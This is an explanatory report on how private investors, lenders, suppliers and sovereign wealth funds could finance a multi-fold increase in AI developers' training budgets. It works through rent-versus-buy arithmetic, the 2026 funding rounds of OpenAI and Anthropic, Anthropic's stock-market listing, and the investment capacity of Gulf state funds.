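# How fast private and sovereign capital can finance a multi-fold jump in AI training budgets

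## What a jump in an AI training budget costs, and who pays first

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build artificial intelligence (AI) models by training them, which means using software to repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it does well on a huge number of examples and tasks. Training runs on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a city. Models trained with more computing power, or "compute", have tended to be more capable, so developers have bought or rented more of it every year.

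Shareholders, banks, insurers, cloud companies, chip makers and governments provide much of the money AI developers spend. If they agreed to finance a sudden rise in spending, developers could train much larger models within a year or two. How much they would need to provide depends first on what one counts. Public discussion conflates the cost of one model, the yearly cost of developing models, a developer's whole computing bill and the investment of the entire industry, which can differ by a factor of a hundred.

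### What counts as a training budget

A developer's training budget is what it spends in a year on computing to train models and run the experiments behind them. It excludes inference, the computing used to serve customers.

The final training run, which produces the version a company releases, takes up only a small part of that budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the research computing that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed in their stock-market documents with estimates of what their released models cost to train. At MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo video models, final runs made up about 12% of research computing (90% confidence interval: 6% to 24%), a ratio Epoch AI considers comparable to OpenAI's. A developer could therefore double its largest run by cutting experiments, without raising its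 budget, so a much bigger model is weak evidence of a much bigger budget.

OpenAI's figures give an idea of how a compute bill divides between training and serving. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the company spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research computing (a cost spread over several years) and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so the training budget, including research, was roughly 70% of the bill. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research and development computing, while its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports of $16 billion for all of OpenAI's cloud computing. That puts the 2025 share at a little over half, but this is a rough estimate because it compares a projection with a later press figure.

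Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the year before. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. That quarter annualises to close to $40 billion, but Anthropic's actual bill for the first nine months of 2026 was about $19 billion. The first quarter reportedly cost around $3 billion and the second $5.6 billion, the second figure coming from the prospectus described in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Most of the $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's November filing falls in later years.

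If training takes 40% to 56% of this spending, OpenAI's training budget for 2026 would be $20 billion to $28 billion, and Anthropic would currently be spending $16 billion to $22 billion a year on training. The upper end of that range is OpenAI's share in 2025, and the lower end allows for serving to have grown faster than training since then. These are guesses based on one company's old ratio, but $20 billion is a reasonable round figure for either developer.

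Capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, is far larger. Most of it comes from hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and data-centre companies. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their full-year forecasts total $720–740 billion, which covers ordinary cloud services and Amazon's warehouses as well as AI. Adding this total to the developers' compute bills would count the same chip twice, once when Microsoft buys it and again when OpenAI rents it.

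### Three to ten times in two years

A "multi-fold" jump means a training budget becomes three to ten times as large within about two years, which is a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 per year.

A jump of this size is roughly in line with recent growth in AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling every year and Anthropic's quadrupling, which compounds to nine and sixteen times over two years. Hyperscalers have raised their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, or 2.9 times over two years. To reach the bottom of the range, a developer would therefore need to grow its budget only as fast as hyperscalers have grown their investment. To reach the top, it would need to grow slightly faster than OpenAI's compute spending has. Training budgets may have grown more slowly than total compute spending, though. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went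 from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.8.

A multi-fold jump now starts from a much larger base. Quadrupling $433 million took less than $2 billion a year, which a single funding round could cover. Increasing $20 billion tenfold would take $200 billion a year.

Developers have also been able to grow faster than the world's supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. The chips sold each quarter together have about 2.5 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they had room to take over machines that others had already paid for. Anthropic did so in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own models,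 and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Such a deal can raise a training budget without new capital. A developer can also move chips it already rents from serving customers to training, but it loses revenue by doing so.

AI developers can expand their compute faster than the world's stock grows only until they hold most of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with a fifth of the world's compute between them and quadruple their use each year while the world's stock triples, so they hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, their growth depends on new machines. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

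### Renting, and the capital behind the rent

Google and Meta mostly own the computers they train on, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that cloud companies usually publish a price per chip per hour for customers who pay as they go, and negotiate larger contracts in which the customer promises a minimum spend. Either way, renting shifts the need for capital to the cloud company, which has to buy the chips and put up the building before it can charge for them, often by many months.

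A standard formula from finance shows how much capital stands behind a given rent:

yearly rent = K × [r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L) + o]

K is the purchase cost of the assets, r the yearly return the owner requires, L the life of the assets in years, and o the yearly running cost as a share of K. The first term in the brackets, the capital recovery factor, is the equal yearly payment, as a share of K, that would repay the owner in full over L years. A payment that arrives in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t of its face value today. Setting the sum of the L discounted payments equal to K and solving for the payment gives K times this factor. The formula assumes that the owner has a tenant every year and that the assets are worth nothing after L years.

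With illustrative values of r = 10%, L = 5 and o = 10%, the recovery factor is 0.264. Adding the running cost of 0.1 brings the rent to about 36% of K. A developer that wants to rent $10 billion of compute a year therefore needs someone to own about $27 billion of assets.

If the chips last only three years, the annual rent rises to about 50% of K. The tenant would then pay nearly $14 billion a year for the same $27 billion of assets, while $10 billion of annual rent would support only $20 billion of assets. The smaller total helps neither the tenant nor the owner, because the tenant gets less compute for its money and the owner has to buy again in the fourth year.

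Epoch AI uses the same method for a large data centre owned by a hyperscaler, with recovery factors of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. A site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The total annual cost, including recovery of the build cost, is about $8.5 billion. Running costs are 2.4% of the build cost, so the 10% in the worked example is high unless it also covers the owner's overheads and idle machines.

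| Assumptions | Yearly cost or rent as a share of purchase cost | Assets behind $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| r = 10%, L = 5, o = 10% | 36% | $27 billion |
| r = 10%, L = 3, o = 10% | 50% | $20 billion |
| r = 10%, L = 5, o = 2.4% | 29% | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model (cost to the owner, no profit margin) | 22% | $45 billion |

The chips' lifespan affects the yearly cost more than any of the other inputs, and it is the only one still unknown for the current generation. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

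At the first row's ratio, tripling a $20 billion training budget adds $40 billion a year of rent and requires about $110 billion of assets. Raising it tenfold adds $180 billion a year of rent and requires about $495 billion of assets, roughly two thirds of the combined total that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. These figures are for one developer, and the total grows if its rivals follow.

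Renting lets a developer spread out the cost of the tripling. Buying the machines would cost $110 billion up front, plus $11 billion a year to run them. Renting them would cost $40 billion in the first year and $200 billion over five years, of which $110 billion repays the purchase, $55 billion covers running costs and $35 billion is the owner's return. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Ignoring its other expenses, that would cover either the extra rent for more than three years or a single purchase of the machines.

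An owner will accept this bargain if it can count on the five years of rent, which is why owners use take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for capacity even if it doesn't use it. A customer that wants machines immediately and for a short time leaves the owner at risk of not finding another tenant, and in a tight market the customer pays more as a result. Short-term rental is therefore the quickest way to enlarge a training budget, but also the most expensive per chip. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute spending, and told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts.

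### Where the capital comes from

Shareholders buy part of a developer, or of the company that owns the data centre, and hope that its value rises. States invest through funds they own, and can also lend, guarantee loans or pay for computers directly. Lenders, such as banks, insurers and bond investors, provide money that the borrower must repay with interest. Landlords buy or build the data centres, sometimes buy the machines in them, and recover the cost from rent. Suppliers such as chip makers and cloud companies invest in their customers, lend to them or guarantee their debts, so that those customers can keep buying.

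All of these are one of two kinds of claim. The first is equity, a share of ownership. The company never has to repay it, and the holder gets whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, which may be a lot or nothing. Only newly issued shares bring the company money. Anthropic warns in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned stock-market listing, that it will receive nothing from shares that existing holders sell.

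Lenders receive interest and repayment on a fixed schedule. They are paid before shareholders but gain nothing extra if the company does well. Suppose an owner buys $27 billion of chips with $20 billion of debt and $7 billion of equity, then leases them out. If the tenant stops paying and the chips sell for $18 billion, the lenders lose $2 billion and the shareholders lose all $7 billion. Shareholders require a higher return because they take losses first. They will fund a promising idea because they share in the gains, while lenders ask for a signed lease.

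Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt that investors committed for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders pay first, in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, with about $24 billion to be paid out by summer 2027. Anthropic's rent then repays them. The chip maker Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. Lenders without that protection, who are also repaid later, earn 8.5%, compared with 5.75% for the largest group of protected lenders.

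Repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes about $8.2 billion a year at an assumed average interest rate of 6%, or $9.1 billion at 10%, before running costs. A lower rate reduces the annual payment, but much less than two more years of useful life would.

A company can also pay with cash from its own business. Free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus its capital expenditure, and it can be higher or lower than profit. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included $2.0 billion of charges that took no cash out of the company. An owner of data centres can have less free cash flow than profit, because it pays for chips at once but records their cost in its profits gradually. If such a company takes in $30 billion a year from operations and buys $27 billion of chips and buildings, it has $3 billion of free cash flow and needs no outside funding. If it wants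 to buy three times as much, it is $51 billion short and has to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders.

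## Equity: private funding rounds, convertible notes and stock-market listings

A developer that wants more compute than it can pay for with its own cash may sell new shares. It never has to repay shareholders, so it can spend the proceeds on training that may earn nothing for years. In 2026 Anthropic raised about $213 billion this way: $30 billion in February, $65 billion in May and just under $118 billion in November. Tripling a $20 billion annual training budget would add $40 billion a year in rent, which the $213 billion would cover for more than five years if Anthropic spent it on nothing else. Raising the budget tenfold would add $180 billion a year and use up the money in about fourteen months.

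### How a large private round works

A private round starts with one or more lead investors, who negotiate the price with the company and put in a large amount themselves. Their investment reassures smaller investors that somebody has examined the accounts. The two sides write the main terms into a short, mostly non-binding document called a term sheet. The company then offers the rest of the round to other investors while lawyers draft a purchase agreement. Signing that agreement commits the investors if its conditions are met. At closing, they send the money and the company issues the shares. A buyer of a very large stake may have to wait about 30 days between signing and closing while US antitrust authorities review the purchase.

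Large rounds often have several closings. Some investors join late, and others pay in instalments, either on fixed dates or when the company meets a target. Committed capital is the amount investors have promised, and drawn capital is the part they have paid. Only drawn capital can pay for chips, although a firm promise may help a developer sign a lease.

Investors in private rounds usually buy preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails or is sold. These shares normally turn into ordinary ones when the company lists on a stock exchange.

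OpenAI waited months to receive all the money from its March 2025 funding round. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led the round and agreed to arrange $40 billion, about $10 billion of it from other investors. OpenAI received the first $10 billion in April. SoftBank could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had failed to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank finished paying in late December, eleven months after the press first reported the talks.

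Agreeing on a round takes much less time. The time from the first press reports of talks to the announcement was about five weeks for OpenAI's October 2024 round, about nine for its March 2025 round and about fifteen for its $122 billion round of March 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 round also took about five weeks. On 11 February, Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) put the expected total at "more than $20 billion", but Anthropic announced $30 billion that same week. The talks may have begun weeks before the first press reports, so these rounds may have taken longer to agree.

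### What a round costs the existing owners

New shares leave the existing owners with a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution. Suppose a company has N shares and investors agree that it is worth P before they put in any money (the pre-money valuation). Each share then costs P/N. To raise an amount M, the company issues M × N/P new shares, and the new investors' part of the enlarged company is

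share sold = M / (P + M) = money raised / post-money valuation

The post-money valuation is a company's value just after the round, including the new money. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's last three large rounds and to the Anthropic rounds listed in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*.

| Round | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
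| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion (committed) | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

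When a company sells a given share of itself, the money it raises is proportional to its valuation. OpenAI sold nearly the same share in its 2025 and 2026 rounds, but investors committed three times as much money in the second. In October 2024, it sold 4.2% of the company for $6.6 billion. The same percentage would have raised $36 billion in March 2026.

The effect is larger still at Anthropic. In March 2025 its pre-money valuation was $58 billion, so raising $65 billion would have handed 53% of the company to the new investors. Fourteen months later the same sum cost 6.7%. Over all four rounds in the table, someone who owned shares before March 2025 and bought no more kept about 75% of their original percentage, while the company took in $111.5 billion. (This leaves out shares for employees and the convertible notes described below.)

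A sudden rise in valuation is therefore the quickest way for equity to finance a multi-fold jump, but a fall means selling more of the company to raise the same sum. PitchBook (2026), a private-markets data company, calculates that to justify its $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. If the margin falls below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of fair value drops by 70% to 81%. After a 75% fall in the pre-money valuation, raising $65 billion would mean selling 22% of the company. A developer in that position would probably need the money more, but its existing owners might well refuse those terms.

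### What investors promised OpenAI in March 2026

Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion) and SoftBank ($30 billion) promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. OpenAI announced these commitments on 27 February at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, and other investors added $12 billion before the round closed on 31 March.

Amazon agreed to pay OpenAI $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions. According to press reports, OpenAI could meet them by listing on the stock market or by reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do). OpenAI had not listed by early December 2026, so Amazon may not yet have paid the $35 billion. SoftBank agreed to pay $10 billion on each of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026. Nvidia's $30 billion investment replaced a much larger one that Nvidia and OpenAI had outlined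 in a non-binding letter in 2025.

Amazon's conditional money and SoftBank's instalments make up $65 billion, or 53%, of OpenAI's $122 billion round. OpenAI could not have spent any of that $65 billion on the day it announced the round.

SoftBank borrowed much of what it invested. For its $30 billion share of the 2025 round, it took out an $8.5 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt or repay by selling assets. It also sold its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion and part of its stake in the phone company T-Mobile US, and borrowed more against its shares in the chip designer Arm. In March 2026 it arranged a second bridge loan, of $40 billion, mainly to fund its second $30 billion investment. This loan has no collateral and runs for about a year.

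SoftBank has to repay its banks, but its OpenAI shares pay it no cash in the meantime. It can sell other assets, issue bonds or find new lenders, all of which get harder if the value of AI companies falls. Borrowing against shares adds a further risk. If an investor borrows $10 billion against $40 billion of shares and the shares lose half their value, the loan rises from 25% to 50% of the collateral's value, and the lender can usually demand cash or more shares. The investor would then need money just when the developer it backs might be seeking another funding round. Some of the equity in AI developers therefore depends on credit markets, even though the developers' accounts show no debt for it.

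### Anthropic's rounds of 2026

GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's February round. Fortune (2026) reported that the round included part of the $15 billion that Nvidia and Microsoft had said in November 2025 they would invest, so adding the November and February announcements together counts some of the money twice. The November deal also committed Anthropic to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

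In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, in a round led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. It reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $47 billion. Orrick's *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H at $965B Post-Money Valuation* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, described the round as completed one day later. Anthropic had raised less than half as much in its February round, fifteen weeks earlier.

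Some investors now back both companies. Bloomberg Law calls this "a practice that was once taboo", because an investor in two rivals may learn the secrets of both. Sequoia first invested in OpenAI in 2021, and Altimeter has described OpenAI as its biggest bet ever. Few private investors can invest this much, so the two developers raise money from an overlapping pool. Adding up what each could raise alone therefore overstates what they could raise together.

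Anthropic has spent little of its equity so far. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. A shortage of equity is therefore very unlikely to have limited its training budget up to that point. The unspent money does make Anthropic's promises to pay more credible, which matters to a landlord about to borrow billions to build for one tenant.

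### Convertible notes

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. The contract sets how many shares the sum lent (the principal) converts into, or how to calculate that number. The holder can take the shares if the company does well, or ask for the principal back if it does badly. Young companies use notes partly because both sides can postpone agreeing on the company's value, and partly because a large supplier may want to invest without holding voting shares.

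Amazon financed Anthropic through convertible notes. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary on the final prospectus, reports that the notes had a principal of $6.2 billion and converted into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 a share. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times the principal. In November, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from its listing and an accompanying share sale to suppliers by issuing 1.42 billion shares, fewer than Amazon received for its notes.

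These notes are also the reason for Anthropic's very large reported losses. Anthropic records them as debt at their current value, not at the $6.2 billion it borrowed. When its shares rise in value, the debt grows, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss. Each $10 rise per share adds roughly $18 billion to the loss.

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. Its operating loss, which excludes the convertible notes, was about $1.3 billion over the same period. An adjustment tied to the company's rising valuation accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half and, as Nolan reported, most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. The adjustment took no cash out of the company, whose first-half cash flow Mowshowitz puts at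 plus $3.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found roughly $40 billion of charges between OpenAI's operating loss and its net loss, and attributes them to the same kind of revaluation.

Amazon, which holds Anthropic convertible notes, booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that $12.3 billion of this came from an upward revaluation after the February round, when some of the notes also converted into preferred shares. Before the listing, Amazon's remaining notes had no market price, so both companies had to estimate their value. Amazon put it at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion.

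Converting Amazon's notes into shares removes that debt but brings Anthropic no new money, because Amazon paid for the notes years ago. A 12% cap on Amazon's ownership slows the conversion. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the listing, and notes for the other 1.55 billion shares can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic has to repay in cash any notes that have not converted by maturity.

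Newer agreements release money in stages. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts that let Google tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue and make some of Amazon's funding depend on how much computing capacity is in place. The revenue targets are redacted in the published versions. Because money on such terms arrives when a developer is already growing fast, it is more useful for extending a boom than for starting one.

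Some notes bring in no cash. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the principal every quarter, so $1 billion of deferred rent grows to about $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic can use the chips immediately and keep its cash for other things.

### Listing on a stock exchange

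In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on an exchange. Pension funds, index funds and households can then buy them, which gives the company access to far more money than private investors hold.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic sends a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
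| 26 October | It publishes the prospectus |
| 2 November | It adds its third-quarter accounts |
| 10 November | It offers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each |
| 18 November | The SEC clears the sale, and Anthropic sells 980 million shares at $83 |
| 19 November | Trading begins on Nasdaq |
| 20 November | The buyers pay, and the sale closes at 1.127 billion shares |

Anthropic (2026) said in June that the draft gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. During such a review, the SEC sends questions and the company revises its document. US rules require a company that first filed confidentially to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before the roadshow, where managers and banks pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic set its price range exactly 15 days after publication. During the roadshow, the banks collect orders and use them to judge what price investors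 will pay.

The process took under six months, but only 25 days of it were public. Most of the preparation doesn't depend on market conditions, so a company that has finished the SEC's review can wait for good news and then list within about a month.

The amount can change even faster. At the middle of the price range, the 825 million shares would have raised about $61 billion. By closing, ten days later, the sale had grown to $93.5 billion, an increase of more than 50%. Part of the increase came from the underwriters, the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them. Anthropic (2026) announced on the day of pricing that they had a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares, 15% of the offering. Underwriters typically sell these extra shares at the start, then use the option if the price rises or buy shares back in the market if it falls, which supports the price. Anthropic's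 underwriters used the full option within two days.

Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion before fees, and shareholders who sold received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven of its suppliers and partners bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $0.5 billion. Google was using an option from its note agreement. Nvidia may have been honouring its 2025 promise to invest up to $10 billion, though this is an inference by Cape Fear Advisors.

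Press reports, including *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. That figure includes employees' share options, Amazon's notes and other claims that may later turn into shares. The shares outstanding after the sale were worth $1.11 trillion. Anthropic's new shares made up 10.6% of the shares outstanding, and just under 8% of the total when those claims are included.

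Issuing new shares usually reduces founders' control as well as their financial stake, which can make them reluctant to do it. Anthropic has removed most of that concern with a special share that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many ordinary shares the company sells. A separate trust appoints most of the board.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September. The November money brings that to about $264 billion, before subtracting fees and the company's spending since September. That is about 30% of its $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, so revenue or borrowing has to cover most of the rest.

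SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026, listed earlier in the year. Press reports before the listing said it aimed to raise about $75 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that Anthropic's sale was larger. SpaceX must also pay for rockets and satellites, so only part of its proceeds can go into training.

OpenAI filed for a listing on 8 June, according to PitchBook, one week after Anthropic, but it had not listed by early December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, still 47% above its March valuation. Selling another 14.3% of the company at that post-money valuation would raise $179 billion.

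### Lock-ups and the market's appetite

Before a listing, employees and early investors normally agree not to sell their shares for a period, often six months. This lock-up keeps the market from receiving far more shares than it can absorb at once. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual and letting some holders sell in the IPO itself. In the end, existing holders supplied only 2% of the shares in the offering, and the lock-up ends in stages.

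MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out when existing shareholders can sell. Employees, directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. About 303 million more shares become available to sell on each of 15 December and 5 January, and 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. After the February release, about 2.75 billion shares will be tradable, up from the 1.127 billion in the offering. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results.

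At the closing price of $88.30 on 20 November, the 1.6 billion shares that become free to sell by early February are worth about $144 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its listing. Sales by their owners would compete for buyers' money with new share issues, including any by OpenAI. Many holders may not sell, particularly if they expect the price to rise.

Early evidence of demand is mixed. Investors bought $93.5 billion of shares at a price above the advertised range. The shares then opened at $111.50 and ended their second day 21% below that, though still 6% above the offer price. A week earlier, the investor Jack Selby had warned that a weak IPO could hurt sentiment towards other AI companies and that the end of lock-ups could add to a wider market fall (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026).

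Central banks have become concerned about whether stock markets can absorb several listings of this size. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) includes a special feature on the risks from large IPOs, share issuance and passive investing. In the foreword, the bank also warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms.

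Index funds make a large listing easier to sell because they have to hold whatever is in their index, usually in proportion to the value of the shares that the public can trade. Suppose an index admits Anthropic when 2.75 billion of its shares are tradable at $88.30, a total of $243 billion, and index funds own a fifth of every company in the index. The funds would need to buy about $49 billion of Anthropic shares, and unless savers were putting in new money, they would have to sell other companies' shares to pay for them. They would buy at whatever the market price was, without judging what the company is worth. As lock-ups end and more shares become tradable, they would have to buy again.

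A listed company can raise money much faster once it has published regular reports for a year. Long-standing US rules then allow it to use a short registration form and sell new shares within days, sometimes overnight. Anthropic would reach that point in late 2027. Until then, it could still sell more shares to the public, but each sale would need a full prospectus, and companies usually promise their underwriters not to issue any shares for the first few months after listing.

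## Sovereign wealth funds and other state money

States are already among the biggest buyers of shares in AI developers. GIC, which invests the Singapore government's reserves, co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, joined that round and OpenAI's in March. Fortune (2026) reports that MGX also took part in Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. Most state money reaches developers through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Global SWF (2026), a consultancy that tracks these funds, puts their combined assets at more than $15 trillion, about twenty times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. The funds can put only a small part of their assets into AI in any one year.

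### How a fund gets its money, and who spends it

State funds in the Persian Gulf get their money mainly from oil and gas. When a government earns more than it spends, it can pass the surplus to its funds. The credit rating agency Fitch Ratings reports that the largest shares of Abu Dhabi's 2025 surplus went to the state investors ADQ and Mubadala. Some also went to MGX, which belongs to Mubadala and the AI company G42.

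A government can also give its fund assets. Saudi Arabia gave its Public Investment Fund (PIF) 16% of the oil company Aramco, worth about $320 billion. That transfer accounts for most of the fund's recent growth, according to Tim Callen in AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF's Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction*. PIF can only spend this wealth by selling the shares, borrowing against them or collecting dividends. In Singapore, which has no oil, the state investor GIC invests past budget surpluses and money the government has borrowed. Temasek, the other large state investor, relies on dividends, sales of its holdings and its own bonds.

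A large investment normally goes to an internal committee, which examines the price and the risk, and then to the board. In the Gulf, members of ruling families often chair the board. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF's board (MEED, *PIF's 2025 results back 2026-30 strategy shift*, 2026), and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs MGX's. A fund like this can move quickly if its chairman wants a deal. Norway's fund, the world's largest at about $2 trillion, follows public rules that let it buy shares only in companies that have listed or intend to, which keeps it out of most private funding rounds.

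### From total assets to yearly capacity

State-owned investors made a record $278 billion of investments in 2025, according to Global SWF. That is less than 2% of sovereign funds' assets, even though the count includes public pension funds. S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026) found $199.9 billion of deals involving sovereign funds up to mid-December. The rest of the funds' wealth is already in assets such as shares, bonds, airports and national companies. Selling some of these would take years, and governments keep others as a reserve for emergencies.

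A rough method for estimating what one fund could put into AI in a year is:

yearly capacity = (new inflows + assets it can sell quickly + borrowing) × share its mandate allows for AI

Mubadala reported $385 billion of assets at the end of 2025. During the year it invested $39 billion and took in $38 billion of proceeds, mostly from selling older investments. The proceeds covered all but about $1 billion of what it invested, so it needed very little new money from the government or lenders. We can only guess how much more it could sell quickly, but selling another 5% of the portfolio would raise about $19 billion.

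Mubadala has not published a limit on its AI spending, so any estimate of one has to rely on its past spending. EnterpriseAM, citing Global SWF, reports that Mubadala put $4.9 billion into AI in 2025, or 15% of its $32.7 billion of deals. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* gives $12.9 billion for AI and "digitalisation" together, or 39% of the total.

| Mubadala, one year | Cautious case | Determined case |
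|---|---|---|
| Government money and new borrowing (assumed) | $0 | $10 billion |
| Proceeds, as in 2025 | $38 billion | $38 billion |
| Extra sale of 5% of its portfolio (assumed) | $0 | $19 billion |
| Total available | $38 billion | $67 billion |
| Share for AI | 15% | 39% |
| Capacity for AI | about $6 billion | about $26 billion |

How state funds invest their cash affects how much computing they can finance more than the amount does. Even $26 billion would cover less than eight months of the extra rent if one developer tripled a $20 billion training budget. The same money would finance more as equity in a data centre, where it can be combined with debt. The AI Infrastructure Partnership, which MGX formed with the asset manager BlackRock and others, aims to invest $100 billion by raising $30 billion of equity and borrowing the rest. At that ratio, $26 billion would support about $87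 billion of assets, most of the $110 billion that the tripling requires.

### The war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 reduced the first term of that formula. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for most of the Gulf's oil and gas. Oil prices rose, but only producers with another export route could benefit fully. Abu Dhabi can export through Fujairah, a port outside the strait, and Fitch Ratings expects its export revenue to stay close to pre-war forecasts. But the war has raised Abu Dhabi's spending, and Fitch projects a 2026 budget deficit of 2.2% of GDP, excluding investment income. That would be the first deficit since 2020, so there may be no surplus to share among Mubadala, MGX and the rest. Qatar and Kuwait depend far more on the strait, and Harici reports that the World Bank expected both economies to shrink by more than 5%.

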